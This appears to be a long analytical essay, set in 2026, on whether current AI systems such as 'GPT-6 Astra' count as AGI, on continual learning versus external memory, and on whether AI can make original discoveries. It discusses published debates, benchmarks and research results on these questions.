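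A list someone reconstructs in 2026 is weak evidence of what they would have accepted in 2018. The criteria are also easy to satisfy, because "meaningfully attempt" doesn't require success. When a reader complained that the post gave no examples, the author replied that his readers could see for themselves, and he later said he wasn't trying to make a rigorous argument. He was alarmed and hoped the announcement would lead people to act.

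One commenter thought a better test was whether a model could replace a junior remote worker or AI researcher, and said that no system was close, mainly because of weak long-range planning and continual learning. Another had been impressed by the previous year's Opus 4 at programming until it got confused by tasks only slightly outside its specialities, and expected Opus 4.6 to have a milder version of the same problem. A third insisted that "general" can't allow exceptions, because AGI got its name by contrast with narrow AI, though people aren't general by that standard either.

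Another comment repeats the philosopher Toby Ord's analogy of hikers climbing into a cloud, who can't identify the step at which they entered it but at some point are clearly inside. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports a similar view from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had expected AGI to come in one big moment but found that it came in bits and pieces.

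The best argument for this view is that AI abilities are uneven. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls "savant" systems, which are superhuman at some things and far below people at others. Schneider uses them to criticise the assumption that AI will move in a straight line from narrow to human-level to superintelligent. If she is right, there may never be a model that matches people evenly, because by the time its last weakness disappears, it will be too far ahead in everything else to be called "human-level". There would then be no distinct stage between today's models and superintelligence.

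Even if current systems are already AGI, major improvements could remain. A model that kept what it learned from every correction, for example, could change in usefulness more than it would from any gain in exam scores, whether or not anyone called the change "real AGI".

### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman made his claim at a press briefing for Astra's launch on 3 September 2026. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) adds that he left it "up to the reader to decide for themselves". He thought people looking back in a few years would date AGI to around the time of the launch, and perhaps to Astra itself. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)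 reports that he ended the briefing with the words quoted in its headline.

He was vaguer about the exact model in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that "we're into the AGI era now", but that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it. He considered it an implementation detail whether a model stores memories in its weights or in a scratchpad; what mattered to him was whether the system can learn from its user and adapt.

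None of this was a formal declaration by OpenAI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) recounts, from another outlet's report, that when a reporter asked Brockman whether the company was declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's launch posts listed benchmark results and didn't use the term. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Still, Brockman is a co-founder and was speaking at a company event, so he must have known that his remarks about AGI would make headlines.

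Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He congratulated OpenAI and mentioned that the company had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more "coming online next". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas, who had called the site's town "the birthplace of AGI".

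Both men had a commercial interest in the claim. Brockman was launching a product, and Nvidia supplies OpenAI's chips and had invested $30 billion in the company in February. They could still be right, but their word shouldn't count for much without an argument. The same weekend, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting voluntary slowdowns. So someone who knew Astra well could take it very seriously without announcing AGI.

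Huang has also changed his standard. In 2023 he described AGI as software that could do reasonably well on tests of normal human intelligence, and expected it within five years (Find Way, 2026, *Jensen Huang's definition of AGI says a lot*). In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). Fridman had proposed a different test, an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth over a billion dollars. In September Huang gave no standard. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, said that Astra's ability to build such a company remains "a hypothetical" until someone sees it happen (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

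Roytburg also describes a test that doesn't depend on a definition of AGI. The economist Basil Halperin argues that if investors expected AI to speed up growth enormously, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Real rates had climbed three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but they barely moved when Astra was released. This is some evidence that investors don't expect Astra to do most of the world's work soon. It is little evidence either way about whether Astra has general intelligence in Chen and colleagues' sense, because a system could have that without transforming the economy.

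### Marcus's reply

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a post by the research firm Forrester, quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". According to the Mexican business magazine Expansión, Marcus also argued that good results on some benchmarks don't show that a system is generally capable, and that Astra still doesn't meet conventional definitions of AGI.

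The complaint about definitions is plainly right about Huang's post. Forrester replies that Marcus helped write *A Definition of AGI* but instead used the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, some of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The list dates from 2024, so Marcus didn't invent it to exclude Astra. But the definition he signed uses a well-educated adult as its standard, and such a person usually can't write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, so failing to write one wouldn't show that Astra falls short of the standard. The definition itself would have given him a better argument, because it tests long-term memory storage.

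Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat [his] hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, objected instead that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra by. Her objection counts against Huang's certainty, but it would count equally against anyone's certainty that Astra isn't AGI.

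### Astra and the published tests

On 10 September the AGI Society tried to supply the missing standards by comparing Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It acknowledged that none of these tests is generally accepted. For some of them, the nearest evidence comes from elsewhere, such as the *Remote Labor Index*.

| Test | What a system has to do | Evidence about Astra |
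|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game (Turing) | Converse like a person | Only from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Originate something its designers can't account for through its design | Only from earlier GPT models |
| Psychometric tests | Do well on the kinds of test psychologists give people | Published AGI Scores stop at GPT-5, with 57% |
| Anytime Universal Intelligence Test | Adapt to many computer-generated environments | Nearest result is ARC-AGI-3, which Astra nearly completed with one harness |
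| Nilsson's Employment Test | Do the jobs people are paid to do | Nearest result is about 21% of freelance projects |
| Coffee Test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar home | Needs a robot |
| Robot Student Test | Earn a degree alongside human students | Needs a robot |
| Piaget-MacGyver Room | Solve problems built from ordinary objects in a room | Needs a robot or a simulated room |
| Marcus–Brundage list | Do at least eight of ten tasks | The bet runs until the end of 2027 |

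The clearest shortfall is in employment. Other scores below 100% are harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use; 41.4% on AutomationBench; and 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. No single person could answer most of those questions, so the last score doesn't show that Astra falls short of the human level.

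Astra has no body, so it can't attempt the tests that need a robot, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. A supporter of Brockman can fairly ask critics not to count these tests as failures. But Astra hasn't passed them either, and someone who claims that a system is general has to provide evidence across the range of tasks the claim covers.

The AGI Society also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped formalise and check it. The proof is evidence about what OpenAI can build but not about whether Astra is AGI, because "general" refers to the breadth of one system.

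### Have critics moved the goalposts?

People who think AGI is here often accuse critics of raising the standard whenever a machine meets it. The complaint is older than LLMs. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recalls that chess served as a proxy for thinking but mattered less after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that we redefine "real intelligence" in this way.

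To check the charge, we need criteria that people wrote down before 2020, not ones they remember holding.

| Earlier criterion | Have systems met it? | What people did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass for a person in conversation (Turing, 1950) | Yes, in short tests | Mostly dropped it |
| Take over wherever industry or the military needs a human mind (Gubrud, 1997) | No | Kept it in definitions based on work |
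| Learn from experience and from teachers (Pennachin and Goertzel, mid-2000s) | Disputed | Kept it |
| Make coffee in an unfamiliar home (the Coffee Test) | No | Often dropped it, by excluding physical tasks |
| Outperform humans autonomously at most economically valuable work (OpenAI, 2018) | No | Kept it, though Brockman now speaks of a "spiritual concept" |
| Acquire new skills efficiently (Chollet, 2019) | In small games, yes; in general, unknown | Kept the definition but replaced the tests |

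The charge that people change the tests for intelligence once machines pass them fits the Turing test best. It was the most famous standard for machine intelligence for decades, and it lost much of its importance once models could pass it. But there was a good reason to give it less weight, since philosophers had argued long before LLMs existed that a look-up table could pass the test without being intelligent. Dropping chess was reasonable too. People had assumed that a machine able to beat Kasparov would be able to do many other things, and Deep Blue beat him but could not do them. It makes sense to change a test when a machine can pass it without having the abilities the test was supposed to indicate.

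That defence doesn't cover new demands such as Pulitzer-calibre books or Nobel-calibre discoveries. None of these earlier definitions included them, and requiring them would disqualify nearly every human.

Meanwhile, some standards for AGI have become easier to meet. Gubrud's AGI could run a mine, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities and the Forecasting Research Institute counts only occupations that are mainly non-physical. *AGI is Here* sets aside continual learning. Huang first used human-level tests as his criterion, then a billion-dollar company, and then gave no criterion.

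The accusation that critics have raised the standard for AGI is weakest for learning from experience, which was a requirement long before LLMs existed. Critics do raise the standard when they say that Astra isn't AGI because it can't write a prize-winning novel, but not when they object that an assistant forgets last month's correction about freight charges.

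## Whether external memory can replace learning in the model

A note in a file can stop an assistant from repeating a mistake about freight charges. The main dispute about continual learning is whether notes could work as well for everything a person learns in a job. If long context windows, written notes and searches can replace lasting changes to the weights, developers can achieve continual learning by improving the software around the model. Otherwise, a model with frozen weights will eventually fall behind a person who stays in the same job for years, however well it performed in the first week.

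Nobody disputes that notes can hold facts. The firm's assistant can look up a supplier's bank details at least as reliably as a clerk can remember them. People disagree about whether notes can also provide the other things that experience does, such as new concepts and better judgement. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) takes a broad view of continual learning, in which a system's abilities can accumulate in its harness as well as in its weights. Byrnes has a narrower idea of "real" continual learning, and he thinks no context window or set of notes can provide it.

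### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Byrnes's main examples of continual learners are AlphaZero, the human brain, and the deep Q-network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games. Each has a way of choosing its next action and a separate rule that permanently changes its weights, or connections, to improve later actions. These systems can start out knowing nothing, build new skills on old ones, and discover strategies that nobody showed them. He thinks people who propose longer context windows are trying to solve the smaller problem of keeping track of information, since no set of notes could give a 15-year-old what 20 years of work in a field would.

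In March 2026, Byrnes argued that LLMs can't pick up the ability to keep learning by imitation, even though they learn from text by people who kept learning all their lives. Suppose a deep Q-network learns the game Breakout from scratch, improving over a million rounds of practice. Someone records its moves and trains a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, to predict the next move. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by repeatedly predicting what the Q-network would do.

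Byrnes says that another ten million moves would not make the transformer play far better than anything in the recording. The Q-network could keep improving because its weights keep changing. The transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of those changes using only its activations, the temporary signals that pass through the network as it reads its context.

Byrnes accepts that a perfect imitator could do this. His example is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that considers every possible program and favours the shortest ones that fit the data. It would need a computer of unlimited power. He compares the two imitators in a table, which runs roughly as follows:

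| | Solomonoff induction | A transformer trained to predict the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations it can consider | Every algorithm that a computer could run | Whatever a trained transformer can do in one pass through its layers |
| What produced the recording | A deep Q-network that updates its own weights | A deep Q-network that updates its own weights |
| What it arrives at with enough data | The deep Q-network itself | The transformer that comes closest to the deep Q-network |

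The ideal imitator can find the Q-network's learning algorithm because it is one of the programs the imitator considers, whereas the transformer is limited to the nearest match among things transformers do. Running even one large learning algorithm takes a lot of compute, so an imitator can't realistically try many of them. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a learning algorithm produces after millions of steps is to run it for that many steps and let the weights change, but the developer is then running the algorithm itself instead of an imitation.

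He thinks the same holds for people. An LLM can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying introductory category theory. But it can't imitate his learning process in a way that would still work if he spent years developing a field that isn't in the training data.

Byrnes calls this a narrow point and asks readers not to conclude that LLMs are stupid or can't scale to superintelligence. He grants that in-context learning can imitate a few weight updates, so future LLMs might reproduce what a group of human geniuses could work out in a minute, though not in a century. The argument doesn't rule out adding code that updates an LLM's weights. By his standard, that would be real continual learning, but he doubts that a closed group of LLMs could use it to teach themselves useful new concepts.

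The imitation argument doesn't by itself show that memory can't replace learning. A fixed model might lack the learner's algorithm and still manage well with good notes. To rule that out, Byrnes needs the further claim that an LLM can't use a set of new, interrelated concepts fluently if they exist only in its context window.

### Could a model learn from its own notes?

Byrnes supports the further claim with another thought experiment, in which developers train an LLM on text without linear algebra or anything derived from it, then put a linear algebra textbook in its context window. He predicts that the model couldn't answer tricky questions that go beyond the book. The book explains eigenvectors in terms of matrices, and someone who has never heard of either can't understand the explanation. A student would study the book for weeks, and her brain would change until the explanation made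 sense, but the LLM's weights stay the same for every token it writes.

One commenter replied that the model doesn't have to understand everything at once. Within a single pass, information in a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones, which limits how many steps of reasoning can build on each other. But each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass, so reasoning in writing allows many more steps. The model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to itself, and use that explanation when it gets to eigenvectors. Byrnes answered that such notes only add pages to the textbook, and the model still has to understand them in a single pass.

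The commenter agreed that current models would fail this test but thought that reinforcement learning might teach later models to write better explanations for themselves and to notice when an explanation isn't working. Developers already reward models for succeeding at long tasks, and learning along the way helps more as tasks get longer. Byrnes thinks this training can't produce an open-ended learner either if the weights are frozen afterward. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so both views are untested. The commenter's suggestion seems possible but, as the commenter admitted, could be extremely inefficient.

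Some researchers claim to have trained transformers that acquire a learning algorithm from recordings of one being trained. A commenter cited a graph in which the student transformer seemed to outperform the teacher algorithm. Byrnes pointed out that the graph probably showed only the early part of the teacher's training, so the student could have copied strategies from the later part, and the commenter conceded that he had misread it. Byrnes also suggested a better experiment, which would end the recording while the teacher is still improving and check whether the student goes on to beat the best performance in the recording.

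One small result supports the other side. A commenter trained a small network to imitate a simple rule for choosing between slot machines over 50 steps, and reported that it kept learning successfully up to step 100. Unlike standard transformers, the network had a memory that it updated at every step. So imitation can transfer at least some learning rules, but keeping track of which machine pays best is much easier than inventing linear algebra.

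Another objection is that ten years ago, the same reasoning would have ruled out LLMs doing eight-hour programming tasks. Byrnes replied that a model that has read billions of lines of code can do such tasks by recombining what it knows, without learning anything new. If he is right, most office jobs may not require real continual learning either, since a bookkeeper, for example, rarely needs a concept that nobody has written about. His argument would then matter mainly for research and other work that depends on new ideas.

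### Why changing the weights is hard

Developers could let a model's weights change during use, but this risks catastrophic forgetting, because the same weights serve many tasks.

A hypothetical network has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, both equal to 0.5. It books freight correctly when $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, so it can already do this task. It then trains only on customs forms, which it gets right when $w_2 = 0$. Training lowers $w_2$ to zero and leaves $w_1$ unchanged, because $w_1$ has no effect on customs forms. The sum is now 0.5, so the network has forgotten how to book freight. It had room for both skills, since $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$ would satisfy both conditions, and training on a mixture of the two tasks would have found those values.

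Mixing old examples into the new training data is therefore a common remedy, but it becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. Researchers have also tried to protect the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that researchers worried too much about forgetting because they experimented on small networks. A network that seems to have lost earlier knowledge often still contains it, and retraining the last layers can recover it. Larger, pre-trained models also tend to forget less. If they forgot as badly as small networks do, the usual sequence of pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning wouldn't work.

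Transformer, however, mentions some evidence that larger LLMs forget more. Training in stages works, which shows that developers can manage forgetting when they choose the data and its order carefully. It is weaker evidence that forgetting would be manageable in a model that has to learn from whatever an office manager types.

Training can also make a network worse at learning new things, a problem called loss of plasticity, though standard techniques reduce it. Lampinen thinks the weakest point of current LLMs is that their learning doesn't accumulate well. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and learning it may improve their understanding of the earlier ones. LLMs have learned far more than any mathematician, yet they can't always learn a new field as efficiently as that knowledge would suggest.

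Somebody also has to decide what the model should learn. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that current methods still depend on people to supply neatly prepared data. Real feedback can be mistaken or malicious, and if every user could change a model's weights, some would teach it to be racist. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning afterward.

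### How well notes and long contexts work

External memory avoids most of these problems, which helps explain why most chat services now use some form of it, but it is harder to show that external memory makes a system better at its job.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six areas, including programming, sales forecasting and predicting disease outbreaks. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share it leaves unused. An agent that learns how the database works should need fewer queries over time. Halfway through, the database is reorganised, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer correct.

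A strong model could get a high score without learning anything, so the researchers also run each system on every question with no memory of the others. If $r_{\text{exp}}$ is the average score with experience, $r_{\text{fresh}}$ the average without it, and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible average, the normalised gain is

$$\frac{r_{\text{exp}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

For example, if an agent scores 40% without experience and 55% with it, and the maximum is 100%, it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

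The simplest system performed best. It kept the full history in the context window of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad that it updated itself. ACE, a more elaborate system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained only 8.6% and cost the most, at about $63 per run. Agents often stuck to wrong conclusions they had formed early on, or gave too much weight to the latest examples.

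These results show that a model with frozen weights can get better at a job through experience, but the systems missed most of the improvement available. The full record worked better than notes, which is a bad sign for relying on notes once the record outgrows the context window. Astra's much higher score on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness preserved its reasoning fits the same pattern. None of the systems that Asawa and colleagues tested changed its weights, so the results can't show whether doing so would have helped. The models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, are also older than the current leaders.

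### Moving lessons into the weights

Periodic retraining is the established way to get experience into the weights. One commenter on Byrnes's argument suggested treating a whole line of models as the learner. ChatGPT as a product has learned a good deal from users' complaints over the years, even though no single version learned much after its release. This is learning in a sense, but it is too slow and general to pick up one firm's freight rule.

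A firm can make smaller changes with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original model frozen. Google offers LoRA to customers adapting its Gemini models. According to Transformer, each set takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, but the method can't handle large changes in skill.

Google's researchers have also tried building the division into the model. Their Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays fixed. Their later approach, Nested Learning, updates some layers quickly and others slowly. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it was far smaller than commercial LLMs, and the benchmarks didn't test whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. Liu told Transformer that such designs probably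 just make a model forget a little less.

Self-distillation can work with an ordinary LLM. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the fact that a model often does much better when it sees an example. One copy of the model, the teacher, gets a question together with an expert's answer. Another copy, the student, gets only the question and writes its own answer. At each token, the training program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student gradually learns to perform like the teacher without seeing the example.

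If $x$ is the question, $c$ the expert's demonstration and $y$ the student's answer, the method in its basic form lowers the average, over the student's own answers, of

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{student}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x, c)}$$

This average is zero when the two copies behave identically and grows as they diverge. In practice, measuring the difference in the opposite direction worked better.

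Ordinary fine-tuning makes the model copy an expert's answers, which can pull it far from its usual way of writing. In self-distillation, the model practises on its own answers, with a version of itself as the teacher. In one comparison, fine-tuning moved the model almost twice as far from its original behaviour as the teacher was. Smaller changes should do less damage to other skills. Wolfe, in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, is hopeful about reinforcement learning for a similar reason, since it also trains a model on its own attempts.

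In the main test of new knowledge, Shenfeld and colleagues taught a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly. Direct questions covered details in the source articles. Indirect questions required the model to use the new facts, for instance to name the countries that needed international aid that year.

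| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 |
| Further training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Original model with the right article supplied | 91 | 100 |

Self-distillation clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning, particularly on indirect questions, so the model seems to have absorbed the facts rather than memorised particular answers. But the original model did slightly better still when it was given the right article to read. That comparison assumes a perfect search, which real systems don't have, but it is evidence that external memory works at least as well as learning when the material is factual and the search finds it. The model already knew what earthquakes and aid were, so the experiment barely tests Byrnes's claim that new concepts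 have to be in the weights.

The results for skills are stronger evidence that weight updates can work. When the model learned three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones with self-distillation but lost them with ordinary fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, a reasoning model was trained to answer medical questions from examples that gave only the final answers. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, whereas self-distillation raised it to 43.7%.

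Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and takes about four times as long. It also needs a model that is already good at learning from examples. On science questions, it scored lower than fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but four points higher with 7 billion and seven points higher with 14 billion. That trend is promising for large models, though the largest are far bigger than any tested. The student model sometimes started an answer with "Based on the text..." when it had no text. More importantly, the method relies on expert demonstrations, so the office manager's one-line correction wouldn't be enough. Learning from ordinary conversations remains future work.

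### Different changes need different kinds of learning

A later paper, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), compares eight methods in four settings, mostly on another small model, Qwen3-8B. Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, leave the model's weights unchanged. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, and ACE is the playbook system mentioned above. The others include a form of self-distillation, ordinary fine-tuning, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same question.

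As the model moved from using software tools to financial questions and then to biology, GEPA quickly improved by almost 40% on finance but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Self-distillation was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

The ranking was different when the model had to learn facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Self-distillation damaged the model's knowledge of unchanged facts, lowering its score on them from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA was best at learning the new facts, but it also lost some of the old ones. Among the methods that change all of the model's weights, only GRPO learned new facts without this trade-off, and its gains were modest.

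This doesn't contradict the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, because the two versions of self-distillation differ. In the original, the teacher is given the new information. In the later comparison, the teacher is the model from the previous stage, so training pulls the student back towards what it learned earlier. That helps when the earlier knowledge is worth keeping but does harm when it is out of date.

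In another setting, the model had to predict from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise over the next 30 days. The signal was weak and changed over the years. Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on later years, while accuracy on those years fell with GEPA, ACE and GRPO. GRPO probably did poorly because it reinforces whatever earned a reward, and rewards for predicting the stock market are often due to luck.

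In the last setting, which was the most like a job, agents carried out chains of tasks in an email program. Each step depended on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. The ACE playbook raised a larger model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, and fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's from zero to 40%. Both approaches helped at every length, but success was close to zero by ten steps. We can't tell which approach is better, because they were tested on different models and the fine-tuned model learned from a stronger agent's successes instead of its own experience.

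*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompt-based methods aren't enough in most settings. That is fair for the model it tested, but larger models use their context better, so notes might work considerably better for them. The finding that no single method works best in every setting seems more likely to remain true, because an assistant needs to remember new rules, drop old ones, and ignore coincidences, and the same kind of evidence can call for any of these responses.

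### Is the problem nearly solved?

Dwarkesh Patel expects continual learning to take years to solve, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has named it among the abilities that current systems lack. Transformer, however, quotes Dario Amodei as saying in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem is "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. According to Byrnes, Amodei has since suggested that longer context windows might be enough.

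Others doubt that the problem needs a separate solution. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects that scaling current systems further will produce something indistinguishable from the way people learn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks LLMs would transform the world even if they never learned continually. His view is compatible with Patel's claim that a general intelligence needs to learn, since a system can be enormously useful without being able to do every job.

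The published evidence partly supports both sides. Results from self-distillation suggest that forgetting, long the best-known obstacle, is easier to reduce than many people expected, which fits Amodei's view. But in mid-2026, Asawa and colleagues found that frontier systems missed about three quarters of the possible gain from experience, on tasks much shorter than a job. No public result shows an LLM learning an unfamiliar job over several months as a person would. Anthropic or another company may have better unpublished methods, but outsiders can't give that possibility much weight.

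### A test that could settle it

Researchers could test which side is right by giving models and people several months of work in an unfamiliar job. The job might be in the customs office of an invented country, with its own laws and categories of goods. The concepts should build on each other, so that a ruling in the fourth month makes sense only to someone who understood a distinction introduced in the second. The import firm would be a poor choice because LLMs already know bookkeeping and would only need notes on a few odd rules.

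Three copies of the same model would do the job. The first would start each morning with no memory of earlier days. The second would have frozen weights but the best available notes, search and context window. The third would have the same aids and would also update its weights every night. Human newcomers would do the same work with the same documents and a notebook. The models and the people would get only the feedback that a job normally provides, such as rejected forms and occasional corrections from a manager, because working out what to learn is part of the ability being tested. Some of the laws would change halfway through.

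Each month, the researchers would measure how much better each worker did than one without experience, as in *Continual Learning Bench*. Because they can't erase a person's experience, they would have to hire new people each month for the human comparison and give them the same cases on their first day. They would also retest the models on ordinary skills to detect forgetting, and record what each approach cost.

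If the model with frozen weights kept pace with the people until the end and nightly updates added nothing, external memory would have replaced learning in the weights, at least for a job of that length and difficulty. If the frozen model did well for a few weeks and then levelled off, while the people and the updated model kept improving, learning in the weights matters. Both models levelling off would be the hardest result to interpret. Byrnes would expect this, but it could also mean that the researchers had used a poor method of updating the weights.

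## Whether current systems can make original discoveries

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks AGI must be able to have new ideas as well as learn what people already know. He has proposed what he calls the Einstein test, in which developers would train a system only on knowledge from before a certain date, then see whether it arrives at relativity without help.

Reports give two versions of the test. In the Free Press Journal (2026), the cut-off is 1911 and the target is general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. According to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (roughly, "Hassabis changes his tune on AGI"), Hassabis proposed in February 2026 to stop at 1901 and ask for Einstein's papers of 1905, which include special relativity and $E=mc^2$. He may well have described it both ways, but the two versions start from different knowledge. By 1911, Einstein had published special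 relativity and had argued that gravity feels the same as acceleration, which was his best clue to general relativity. A system trained only up to 1901 would have neither, though its target would also be closer to what was already known.

### Four abilities in one discovery

"Original discovery" can mean at least four things, and general relativity took all of them.

| Ability | What Einstein did |
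|---|---|
| Solving a stated problem | Explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers since 1859 |
| Finding a new method | Applied the geometry of curved spaces to gravity |
| Posing a worthwhile question | Asked whether the principle of relativity also holds for accelerating observers |
| Forming a new concept | Treated gravity as the curvature of space and time |

A system could have some of these abilities without the others, so the wording of the Einstein test matters as much as the cut-off date. An examiner who asks for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity has supplied the question, and one who mentions curved space has supplied most of the concept.

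### Why the test is hard to run

Later knowledge can leak into the training data in many ways. A scanned book from 1890 may have a modern introduction, or a library may have recorded too early a date for a newer book. Keeping later knowledge out of post-training is even harder, because the people who write examples of good answers learned modern physics at school.

There is also too little old text. Two million books from before 1911, averaging 100,000 words each, would contain 200 billion words, less than 3% of what developers use to train a leading model. A model trained on so little text would probably be worse at everything, so if it failed, we couldn't tell whether the cause was a lack of originality or a lack of training data. Developers could have today's models write more text in the style of 1900, but those models were trained on text about relativity, which could leak into what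 they write.

Neither report mentions anyone trying the test. We would learn more from a pass than from a failure, because a pass would show, if nothing had leaked, that a system of this kind can form at least one major concept that wasn't in its training data. It is easier to look for originality in problems that are still unsolved, because nobody has written down the answer for a model to find.

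### Most people would fail too

Nearly all the physicists of 1911 had access to the same books as Einstein but didn't come up with general relativity. If AGI has to make a discovery like this, most humans don't seem to have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues made a similar point. They put revolutionary discovery in their top tier of evidence for general intelligence, but said that general intelligence doesn't require it.

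Hassabis could reply that he defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and that Einstein shows how far this range extends. We should then compare a type of machine with the human brain in general, not with one typical person. This reply is consistent, but it implies that the machine should get many attempts. Thousands of physicists had the chance to find general relativity, so one success in thousands of runs should count as a pass.

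A more modest reply is that ordinary people form small concepts all the time. A clerk at the import firm might notice that several delays that look unrelated have the same cause, invent a category for them, and reorganise the files around it. A system that could never do this would lack an ability most people have, which is a reason to test for small new concepts as well as for discoveries like relativity.

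### Problems that people had already stated

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. The mathematician Alain Connes called them "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. In 2026, AI systems made progress on stated problems much faster than most mathematicians had expected.

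In July, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reported. The conjecture says that if a polynomial map can be reversed near every point, another polynomial map reverses it everywhere. A counterexample is a specific formula, so checking it takes only algebra, even if it was hard to find.

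OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations followed in September, after an internal model had worked on the problem for 88 hours. According to Scientific American, the proof shows that the equations can "blow up", meaning they predict infinite speed at some points in a fluid. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied this. If Buckmaster is right, the model may have solved the problem using a method that came partly from people. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* (roughly, "Who will get the prize for solving the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician or the AI?") cites a BBC report that researchers have less confidence in this proof than in the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

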